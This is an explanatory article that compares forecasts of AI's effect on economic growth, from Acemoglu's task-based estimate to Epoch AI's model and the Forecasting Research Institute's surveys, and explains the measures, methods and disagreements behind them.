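# Testing Forecasts of AI's Economic Impact: AI 2027, Epoch AI's Projections and the Evidence

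## What forecasts of AI's economic effects predict, and the terms they use

Since 2023 economists, banks and AI researchers have published forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth, and these differ by a factor of several hundred. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. At the high end, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, presented a growth model in *GATE* (2025). On the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 30% a year by 2035, compared with growth of around 2% in rich countries today.

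Some of that gap is real disagreement about AI. Some of it arises because forecasters measure different things over different periods.

### Growth, productivity and the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in that value, after subtracting inflation. Gross world product is the GDP of the whole world.

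Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, can rise because a firm buys its staff better computers or because it finds a better way of using the computers and people it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises only in the second case, so economists use it as their usual measure of technical progress. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI can raise labour productivity in both ways, by leading firms to accumulate more capital and by helping them get more from a given amount of capital and labour.

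The choice of measure changes the numbers considerably. Acemoglu's 0.66% is the gain in TFP. When he includes the investment that AI would attract, he gets a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.16%, though he notes that the extra doesn't improve welfare because people consume less to fund the investment. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), by the OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, forecasts 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of extra labour productivity growth. Many commentators write "productivity" without specifying which they mean, and that alone can make a forecast look 50% larger.

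The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), it drops from 60% to 45% by 2030. That is a fall of 15 percentage points, or 25%, because 15 is a quarter of 60. Forecasters are often careless about this distinction. Acemoglu, for example, writes of "a 0.064% increase in TFP growth annually" but means 0.064 percentage points, so TFP growth of 1% a year would become 1.064%.

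Growth also compounds, and the effect is hard to intuit. US GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). After ten years of 2% annual growth, it would be $39 trillion, or 22% larger. At 3.5%, it would be $45 trillion, or 41% larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median economist forecasts 3.5% growth if AI progresses rapidly. This is a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another happens. At 30%, GDP would reach $441 trillion, nearly fourteen times its present size. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth above 30% explosive.

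In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of only 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. They think 4% to 5% is a far more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years than double-digit growth.

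### The main forecasts

In October 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham began compiling forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. The extended version of the compilation, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), contains fourteen. Twelve put AI's contribution to growth below 3 percentage points a year, and the other two put it at 18 and 30.

The cluster of low estimates is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. By Cunningham's account, the International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe and a European Central Bank estimate for the euro area both reuse Acemoglu's method, and the IMF's also uses his main inputs. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. They based that assumption on Goldman Sachs and one other study, then calculated the effects on output and inflation.

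The table below lists the forecasts that come up most often. Besides those already introduced, it includes Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's note, *AI and Growth* (2024); the investment bank Goldman Sachs's 2023 report; and two AI scenarios from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). There, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI able to perform every task that humans can. The OECD team's newer estimate comes from Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave his figure in a January 2025 podcast interview as a best guess, without a supporting calculation.

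| Forecaster | Date | Quantity | Size | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US TFP | at most 0.66% in total, about 0.06 points a year | ten years |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | 2024 | US TFP | 0.25–0.6 points a year | ten years |
| OECD team, Filippucci and colleagues | 2026 | US TFP | up to 0.9 points a year | ten years |
| Cowen | January 2025 | GDP growth | about 0.5 points a year | long run |
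| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | productivity growth | 0.8–1.3 points a year from history; 0.68 (TFP) from tasks | ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | US labour productivity | just under 1.5 points a year | ten years following widespread adoption |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | GDP growth | from under 0.5 points extra to 15% a year in all | by 2030, in three scenarios |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | output growth | 18% a year in all | after AI can do every task |
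| Epoch AI, *GATE* | March 2025 | gross world product | 30% a year in all | by 2035, default settings |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because most give growth on top of what would have happened anyway, while the 15%, 18% and 30% figures include that ordinary growth. Cunningham lists the 18% and 30% under "Annual Excess Growth", which makes them look slightly more extreme than they are. Goldman Sachs starts its ten-year period only once businesses have widely adopted AI, but Acemoglu omits this condition when he summarizes the figure.

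The figure that causes the most confusion is Korinek and Suh's 18%, the steady annual growth rate their hypothetical economy reaches after machines have taken over all work, which takes twenty years in that scenario. Acemoglu reads the same scenario as a 100% rise in GDP over the next ten years, or about 7% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares the 18% with the 0.71% in Acemoglu's earlier draft and reports a 25-fold difference. But the 0.71% is a ten-year total, so the gap between the annual rates is more than 200-fold.

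Conversable Economist quotes OECD figures showing that labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023. In the OECD's most optimistic case, AI would add 1.3 points a year, about twice that rate. Acemoglu's 0.06 points would be too small to distinguish from noise in the statistics.

### Three ways to forecast

Most of the low forecasts come from adding up measured effects, a method Jonathan Haskel and Carol Corrado call "task accounting". The forecaster estimates the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do or speed up (economists call this exposure), then multiplies it by the savings that trials have found on such tasks to get a national total. Every input can be checked, but the method's weakness is that the inputs describe AI as it was when it was measured. Cunningham complains that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both effectively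 assume AI will get no better. That is slightly unfair to Aghion and Bunel. They don't assume AI becomes more capable, but they do let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which makes more tasks worth handing over to it.

Another way is to extrapolate from the past, which Aghion and Bunel also do. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in 1921–32, as factories reorganised around electricity. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% as computers spread after 1995. These gains of 1.3 and 0.8 points give Aghion and Bunel their range. Both booms ended, and they expect this one to end too, unless AI also speeds up the production of ideas. But the forecast depends heavily on the period chosen. Davidson points out that growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, while world output has accelerated enormously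 over the last 10,000. Extrapolating from the shorter period gives growth of 2% a year, while extrapolating from the longer one can give explosive growth.

The third way is to reason from a model or a story. Korinek and Suh's paper is a clear case because the reader can redo the sum. Once machines can perform every task, output in their model depends only on how much capital there is, and growth settles at

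g = (A − δ − ρ) / η

Here A is the yearly output from one unit of capital, δ the share of capital that wears out each year, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and η a measure of how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. Korinek and Suh set these at 0.5, 0.1, 0.04 and 2, which gives a growth rate of 0.18, or 18%. With A at 0.3, it would be 8%. The speed of AI progress affects only when the economy reaches this rate, not the rate itself. So the 18% is best taken as showing that full automation could remove the usual limit on growth, not as an estimate of how fast the economy would grow. Korinek and Suh present their cases as scenarios, and in their business-as-usual case the economy grows at about 2%.

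Epoch AI's model, which links spending on computing power to automation and automation to output, should be interpreted with similar care. Ege Erdil, one of its builders, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a scenario forecast, meaning a detailed account, with dates, of one possible course of events. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research.

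Few forecasts use only one method. Goldman Sachs's economists added up exposed tasks, then took the timing from the history of electric motors and personal computers. Epoch AI's model includes trends in computing. Combining methods can produce startlingly high estimates, as in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which starts from experiments with professionals doing consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. The calculation takes the measured gain from AI, about 81%, assumes that task times fall by a further 8% a year as models improve, and uses the five-year result, 175%, as the average for the decade. Putting 175% into Acemoglu's formula in place of his 27% then gives productivity growth of 20% over ten years, some thirty times his own estimate. The trend accounts for only part of the difference, because the calculation also drops Acemoglu's allowance for tasks that AI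 could do but not profitably. He counts only 23% of exposed tasks as worth automating, and restoring that allowance reduces the 20% to about 4.6%.

### Five kinds of data between AI and the economy

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), notes written after a conference, Cunningham arranges the available evidence as a waterfall with five levels: capability, uplift, adoption, usage and economic effects.

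Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Testers might give a model a few hundred customer complaints and have experienced agents grade the replies. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. For example, Aghion and Bunel cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of an American firm that gradually gave its support agents an AI tool that suggested replies. The agents' productivity rose by 14% in the first month and by about 25% after three months, an uplift of about 1.25x.

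Adoption is how widely and how intensively people and firms use AI. For call centres, that means how many have an AI tool and how much of the day their agents use it. Usage data show what people do with AI. Researchers at AI companies have sorted large numbers of chatbot conversations by type of task, and similar records could show whether call-centre agents are drafting refund letters or looking up company policy. Economic effects come last, such as firms hiring fewer agents or changes in the agents' pay.

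A large productivity gain for one group of workers can have little effect on the whole economy. If customer service made up 1% of a country's wage bill (an illustrative figure), a 25% gain for every agent would produce a one-time rise of about 0.25% in national output per hour. Firms can also adopt AI without seeing an effect. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. Executives who use AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

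The forecasts start at different levels of this waterfall. Acemoglu starts from exposure and uplift, so a new trial with a much larger uplift would bear directly on his figure. Epoch AI starts further up, with the computing power that produces capability, so the same trial would provide little evidence about whether machines will be doing half of all tasks in 2035. Cunningham complains that researchers are collecting data at all five levels, but few have a theory of how each should move. He compares this to gathering COVID samples without working out how epidemics spread.

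## Forecasting studies in which experts argued and did not converge

Some researchers want to tie forecasts of AI's economic effects much more closely to measurement. Their best evidence is that argument has done little to settle disagreements about AI. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting exercises, had people who disagreed about AI argue for months, and they finished about as far apart as they had started. A survey the institute ran in 2025–26 shows more clearly what economists and AI experts disagree about.

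### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One of its dozens of questions about catastrophes and new technology asked whether world GDP would exceed 115% of its previous peak in any year up to 2100. That would require growth of more than 15% in a single year, compared with about 3% now.

According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions in earlier forecasting contests) began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. The organisers designed the tournament to bring the groups together. Participants had to explain their reasoning and read each other's explanations. They were also rewarded for predicting the other group's answers, which is hard to do without understanding its best arguments. After four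 months of discussion, the median superforecaster had dropped to 2.5% while the median expert was still at 25%, so the gap had widened from fivefold to tenfold.

The participants may have spread their attention over too many questions, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either. But the institute chose them because they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so the exercise is only indirect evidence about economic growth.

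The tournament's result on growth is also less reliable than Asterisk's account suggests. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Asterisk reverses the two numbers). Many of the experts specialised in dangers other than AI, such as nuclear weapons. The median for all experts on the growth question was 19%. The 25% figure is the median for AI specialists, and Hadshar's table lists only five of them. Shortly after the tournament, the institute asked the same question in a survey without rewards or discussion. The median was 5% among 23 AI specialists and 3% among 78 superforecasters.

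The same survey asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as the same jump in world GDP, and the AI specialists' median was 15%. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, so at least some of these specialists gave inconsistent answers. The tournament is still good evidence that argument failed to settle disputes about AI's dangers, but the gap in the growth forecasts could have been much smaller with a handful of different respondents.

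### Why neither side persuaded the other

The Asterisk essayist, a sceptic about explosive growth, took part in the magazine's 2023 debate on the subject (Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*) and finds people still exchanging the same arguments. The essayist argues that these arguments are weak evidence, so they should change people's beliefs only a little. Where people end up therefore depends mostly on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it directly about AI.

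Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how this works:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it weren't. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would move someone at 5% to 7% and someone at 25% to 33%. Moving someone from 5% to 25% takes a ratio of more than 6, and an argument about the economy of 2100 is unlikely to be that strong.

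The essayist admits that this is nearly a tautology, since an argument that changes no minds is weak by definition. The essayist therefore also examines the arguments, starting with a 2026 growth model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Under some assumptions, growth in the model passes 20% a year and keeps accelerating, while under others it continues as usual. Anyone who doubts the assumptions that produce accelerating growth has little reason to change their mind.

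This explanation only partly fits the tournament's numbers. If both groups had heard the same arguments and given them the same weight, both should have moved in the same direction. The superforecasters went from 5% to 2.5%, roughly halving their odds. The same arguments should have brought the experts down from 25% to about 14%, but the experts didn't move. There were so few experts that this could be chance. At face value, though, the groups disagreed about how strong the arguments were as well as about the initial probability. The starting beliefs also don't seem very firm, since the specialists' answer was two-thirds lower when the question mentioned GDP instead of transformative AI.

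Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the tournament, suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions that nobody could check for decades. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

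If the essayist is right, only stronger evidence will bring the sides together, and much of it has to come from measurement. If Karger and colleagues are right, forecasters also need questions that resolve soon enough to show whether their forecasts were wrong.

The economists' position can also be read more sympathetically, as a specific claim about how production works. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the divide to "weak links", the steps in production that hold back all the others. If AI can draw up plans for a house in a minute but the building inspector still takes six weeks, the family doesn't move in much sooner. Jones and Tonetti take such bottlenecks seriously, and Coey quotes figures from them in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Measurement could help here, because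 how much these bottlenecks limit output is at least partly an empirical question.

### Why data alone may not settle it

The journalist Derek Thompson blames the amount of science fiction in discussions of AI on a lack of good official data. But more data would help settle the disagreement only if the two sides expected different results. If both sides considered a result equally likely, its likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule it should not move either side's view.

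Acemoglu would expect weak productivity growth over the next couple of years because he thinks AI's gains are small. Many optimists would expect it too, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology and because, they argue, present evidence understates what later AI will do. Weak growth would therefore do little to show who is right, which illustrates Cunningham's complaint that researchers collect data without a theory of how each number should move. Cunningham asks for more forecasts of economic impacts and more theory of capabilities, as well as more metrics. AI Frontiers is more hopeful. It traces the differences between forecasts to three assumptions and argues that researchers can already test what each one predicts.

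Even basic quantities, such as how exposed a job is to AI, are in dispute. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of this exposure. Two use records of what people do with the chatbots Claude and Copilot. For the other three, researchers ask human experts which skills AI could replace, ask ChatGPT to grade its usefulness on each task, or count mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The five disagree most about the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures of what AI could do in a job tend to be higher than measures of what workers use it for, since much of what AI could do isn't yet happening or isn't worth the cost. Economists who report whether exposed workers are losing their jobs therefore have to say which measure of exposure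 they used.

### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately how much AI will improve and what will happen to the economy if it does, two questions that most forecasts combine. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute worked with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities to survey 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

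Every respondent gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and semi-autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the researchers told respondents that regulation or slow adoption might delay the use of these capabilities. A capability counted only if AI matched humans on cost and reliability.

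On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The AI experts put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 62%, barely higher than the economists' 61%. The public put it at 59% and the superforecasters at 55%.

Respondents then forecast the economy based on what they actually expected, and again assuming each of the three scenarios came true. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for their actual expectations and for the rapid scenario.

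| Quantity | Actual expectation | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| Labour force participation in 2050 | 58% | 55% |

Government and private forecasters mostly expect growth of about 2%, so even the first column is slightly higher than they expect. An extra percentage point a year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. The last ten-year period in which the United States grew faster than 3.5% a year was 1992–2001.

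The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect it to fall to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The Congressional Budget Office projects a rate of 62.2% in 2050. The economists aren't confident about any of this. They see an 80% chance that growth in 2050 under rapid progress will be between 1% and 7%.

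In their written explanations, economists often noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after coming into wide use. Some respondents expected growth to stall wherever human labour remained a bottleneck, as in Coey's account. Others mentioned the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, or expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain. Several said that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

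### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

A respondent's overall growth forecast should be roughly an average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the growth rates expected in each case. Two people's totals can differ because they disagree about how fast AI will progress (the p's) or about how much the same progress would affect economic growth (the g's). The researchers used variance decomposition to estimate how much of the spread in forecasts came from each source. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from the g's. Differences between groups were small compared with those within each group, and every group's median growth forecast was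 2.5%.

The economists' median forecasts show why the growth rate expected in each scenario can matter so much. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and brings 3.5% growth, an overall forecast of 2.5% implies growth of about 2.3% in the other scenarios, though this is approximate because medians don't combine exactly like averages. If an economist raised the probability of rapid progress to 50% without changing the growth forecast for any scenario, their overall forecast would rise only to 2.9%. If they instead kept the probability at 14% but expected 30% growth under rapid progress, it would rise to 6.2%.

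The researchers present this as a correction to Cunningham, who argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Each explanation may be right for different people. Cunningham's compilation includes several published forecasts that assume AI stays at its present level, which is clearly far from assuming that AI will soon do every job. Most of the survey's respondents expected AI to improve a great deal but still forecast ordinary growth. Moll and Imas are an extreme example. They think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, yet their baseline is 4% to 5%.

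There are two reasons to be cautious about the decomposition. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but leave it open after that. Two economists who give different growth rates for 2050 under the rapid scenario might be disagreeing about AI progress in the 2030s and 2040s, and the method would count that as disagreement about the economy. The survey also seems to have missed the views of the best-known AI insiders, or at least they were outnumbered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, far above the median for the industry professionals the institute recruited.

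Still, if the finding is even roughly right, better measurements of AI capability will narrow the gap between growth forecasts less than many people assume. Economists would have to learn what capable AI does to output by observing the firms and industries that use it most.

### How the capability forecasts turned out

Forecasters can already check their predictions about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of these predictions, including some he made as a member of a panel the institute regularly surveys. Most predicted slower progress than occurred.

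| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
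| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important problems solved by October |

The third row refers to the time horizon published by METR, a group that tests AI systems. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human.

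Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would take six months took six to eighteen. When the institute earlier checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, it also found that superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, and that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

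These misses are related, because one mistake would spoil forecasts on several tests at once. AI began improving faster in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, didn't expect that to last. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a test can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. A few months of results had changed his mind, whereas the institute's 22 participants still disagreed after 20 to 80 hours of careful argument.

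The forecasters in Todd's review did much better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But this is little evidence of who is right in the long run, because optimists and sceptics alike mostly expected it. The capability record does suggest that the 39% probability economists gave to slow progress was too high. By the arithmetic above, though, even a large shift in probability towards rapid progress would add only a few tenths of a percentage point to the typical economist's growth forecast.

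People who foresaw AI's progress may not foresee its economic effects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by a co-author of AI 2027, and finds that its technical predictions held up while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Forecasters predicted AI capabilities well by extending steady trends, but that method can fail badly in politics, and Nardo expects the economy to be harder to predict too.

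AI may soon help with the forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios can turn out closest to the truth in 2030, and forecasts for the other two can't be checked. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, some unconditional questions from the 2022 tournament also resolve that year, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services.

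### Acting before the data are clear

Many economists think governments shouldn't wait that long. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". They warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now, and to start building the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer it towards complementing people. Two days later, the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

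Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, gave the main argument for acting early. Societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years with AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). If new institutions take longer to build than AI takes to disrupt an industry, a moderate chance of severe disruption is enough to justify starting early, even without a high growth forecast.

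That helps explain how people with very different forecasts could sign. Cunningham, another organiser, wants economists to take faster AI progress seriously. Acemoglu also signed, although his estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest published. His aim was to redirect AI to benefit workers. The signatories still disagreed about the evidence, and economists in general were split on the basics. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

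The statement drew broad agreement but recommends no particular policy. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, called it too weak because it gives governments no principle to follow. The institute's survey covered specific policies: 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 37% supported a universal basic income and only 14% a job guarantee. They expected retraining to raise labour force participation by a percentage point if AI progress is rapid, keeping about 2.8 million more people in the workforce, but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

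## Acemoglu's estimate from present evidence

Several other forecasters reuse Acemoglu's formula and change only the inputs, so his calculation is worth redoing in full. It multiplies four numbers. He presents it as illustrative and repeatedly warns that nobody can estimate the inputs accurately. His main claim, which is less exact than "0.66%" suggests, is that anyone who takes the existing evidence seriously will find it hard to arrive at very large gains.

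### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. When many tasks get cheaper, the gains add up:

d ln TFP = ∫ χ(z) π(z) dz

The left-hand side is the proportional change in TFP. On the right, z stands for a task, χ(z) for that task's share of GDP, and π(z) for the fraction by which AI cuts its cost. With an average cost saving in place of the individual ones, this becomes:

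TFP gain = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving

Cheaper bookkeeping would also change prices and lead firms to move staff to other work. The formula can leave out these effects because firms in a competitive economy have already put workers where they are worth most, so moving a few more gains almost nothing. It also doesn't matter whether AI replaces the bookkeeper or helps her finish sooner, as long as the cost falls by the same amount.

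The theorem holds only for small changes. The formula multiplies a share of GDP by a cost saving, and neither can exceed 100%, so it can't produce a TFP gain above 100%, or about 7% a year for ten years, even if AI did all the work in the economy at no cost. The formula is therefore useless for studying full automation, but Acemoglu's numbers are far too small for this limit to matter.

### The four inputs

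The first input is the share of the economy exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of American occupations, by how much of each task AI could do, including with software that developers might build on top of existing models. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he puts the exposed share at 20%.

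Firms won't automate a task if the system costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that automation with computer vision, AI that interprets images, would save money on only 23% of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies their figure to every kind of AI. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step", but he had no equivalent estimate for language models. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of GDP.

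He estimates the savings on those tasks by averaging the results of two trials, which gives 27%. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT helped people finish short professional writing tasks 40% faster, and the call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 14% improvement. He leaves out Peng and colleagues (2023), whose programmers finished a small coding job 55.8% faster with an AI assistant, because the job was unusually well suited to the tool.

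These are savings on labour, and exposed tasks also use computers and offices. So he multiplies by labour's share of costs in the exposed industries, which he calculates from the US national accounts as 0.535. The overall cost saving is then 14.4%, and the full calculation is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is 0.66% over ten years. An earlier draft put labour's share at 0.57, which gives the 0.71% that some commentators still quote.

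Larger savings per task make little difference to the estimate. Including the programming trial raises the total to 0.89%. If AI did all the labour in the affected tasks for free, the formula would still give only 2.5% over the decade, because those tasks make up 4.6% of the economy. Acemoglu says that only a larger share of affected tasks would change the result much. In one case, he assumes that the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, making automation cost-effective for 30% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, and gets about 0.9%.

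### Why he calls it an upper bound

Acemoglu expects the true gain to be below 0.66%, partly because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. He cites research suggesting that this took at least twenty years for digital technology. He also notes that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019.

But 0.66% is an upper bound only on the effects Acemoglu counts. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, faster scientific progress, and new tasks that AI might make possible. He thinks new tasks could matter more than cost savings. For example, an electrician could take on harder repairs with a tool that gave reliable advice about unfamiliar faults. Acemoglu excludes such gains partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because he thinks AI companies are more interested in automation and in making money from personal data.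 His low forecast therefore rests partly on a prediction about what those companies will build.

Some new tasks could also raise GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu estimates, in a calculation he calls very speculative, that manipulative advertising, addictive social media and the arms race between hackers and security firms could add 2% to GDP but reduce welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%.

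Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 1.4% to 1.56% over the decade if AI set off a large investment boom. He expects the share of national income going to owners of capital to rise by about 0.3 percentage points, whereas in Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario labour's share falls by 15 points by 2030. This difference in the labour share would be much easier to detect than Acemoglu's productivity gain.

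### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu also lowers his own estimate because he thinks the trials tested AI on work that suits it. He calls a task easy for AI to learn, even if it is hard for a person, when success can be measured reliably and the link between action and outcome is simple. Examples are boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code, which anyone can check by running it.

Finding the cause of a persistent cough is a hard task in Acemoglu's sense. The answer depends on the patient's history and on many rare conditions, and there is no large collection of confirmed diagnoses to learn from. So AI has to learn mostly by imitating doctors, without a good way to tell which doctors are best. He therefore expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor, which limits the savings.

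To estimate how much exposed work is easy, Acemoglu and his research assistant sorted 500 tasks by hand and trained an algorithm to classify all 4,089. The algorithm gave "maintaining equipment service records" a 98% chance of being easy, and interviewing credit card applicants about 10%. It put the chance for writing papers on climate research at 67%, which Acemoglu thinks is too high. Overall, he estimates that 73% of the exposed work is easy.

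He had no trials of hard tasks, so he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half the figure from the call centre. After the adjustment for labour's share of costs, that becomes 3.7%:

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

The first term covers easy tasks, which make up 3.3% of GDP, and the second covers hard tasks, which make up 1.3%. The total is 0.53%. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely estimated directly how gains vary across tasks and firms. But the guess about hard tasks has little effect here, since a saving of zero on them would only reduce the total to about 0.48%.

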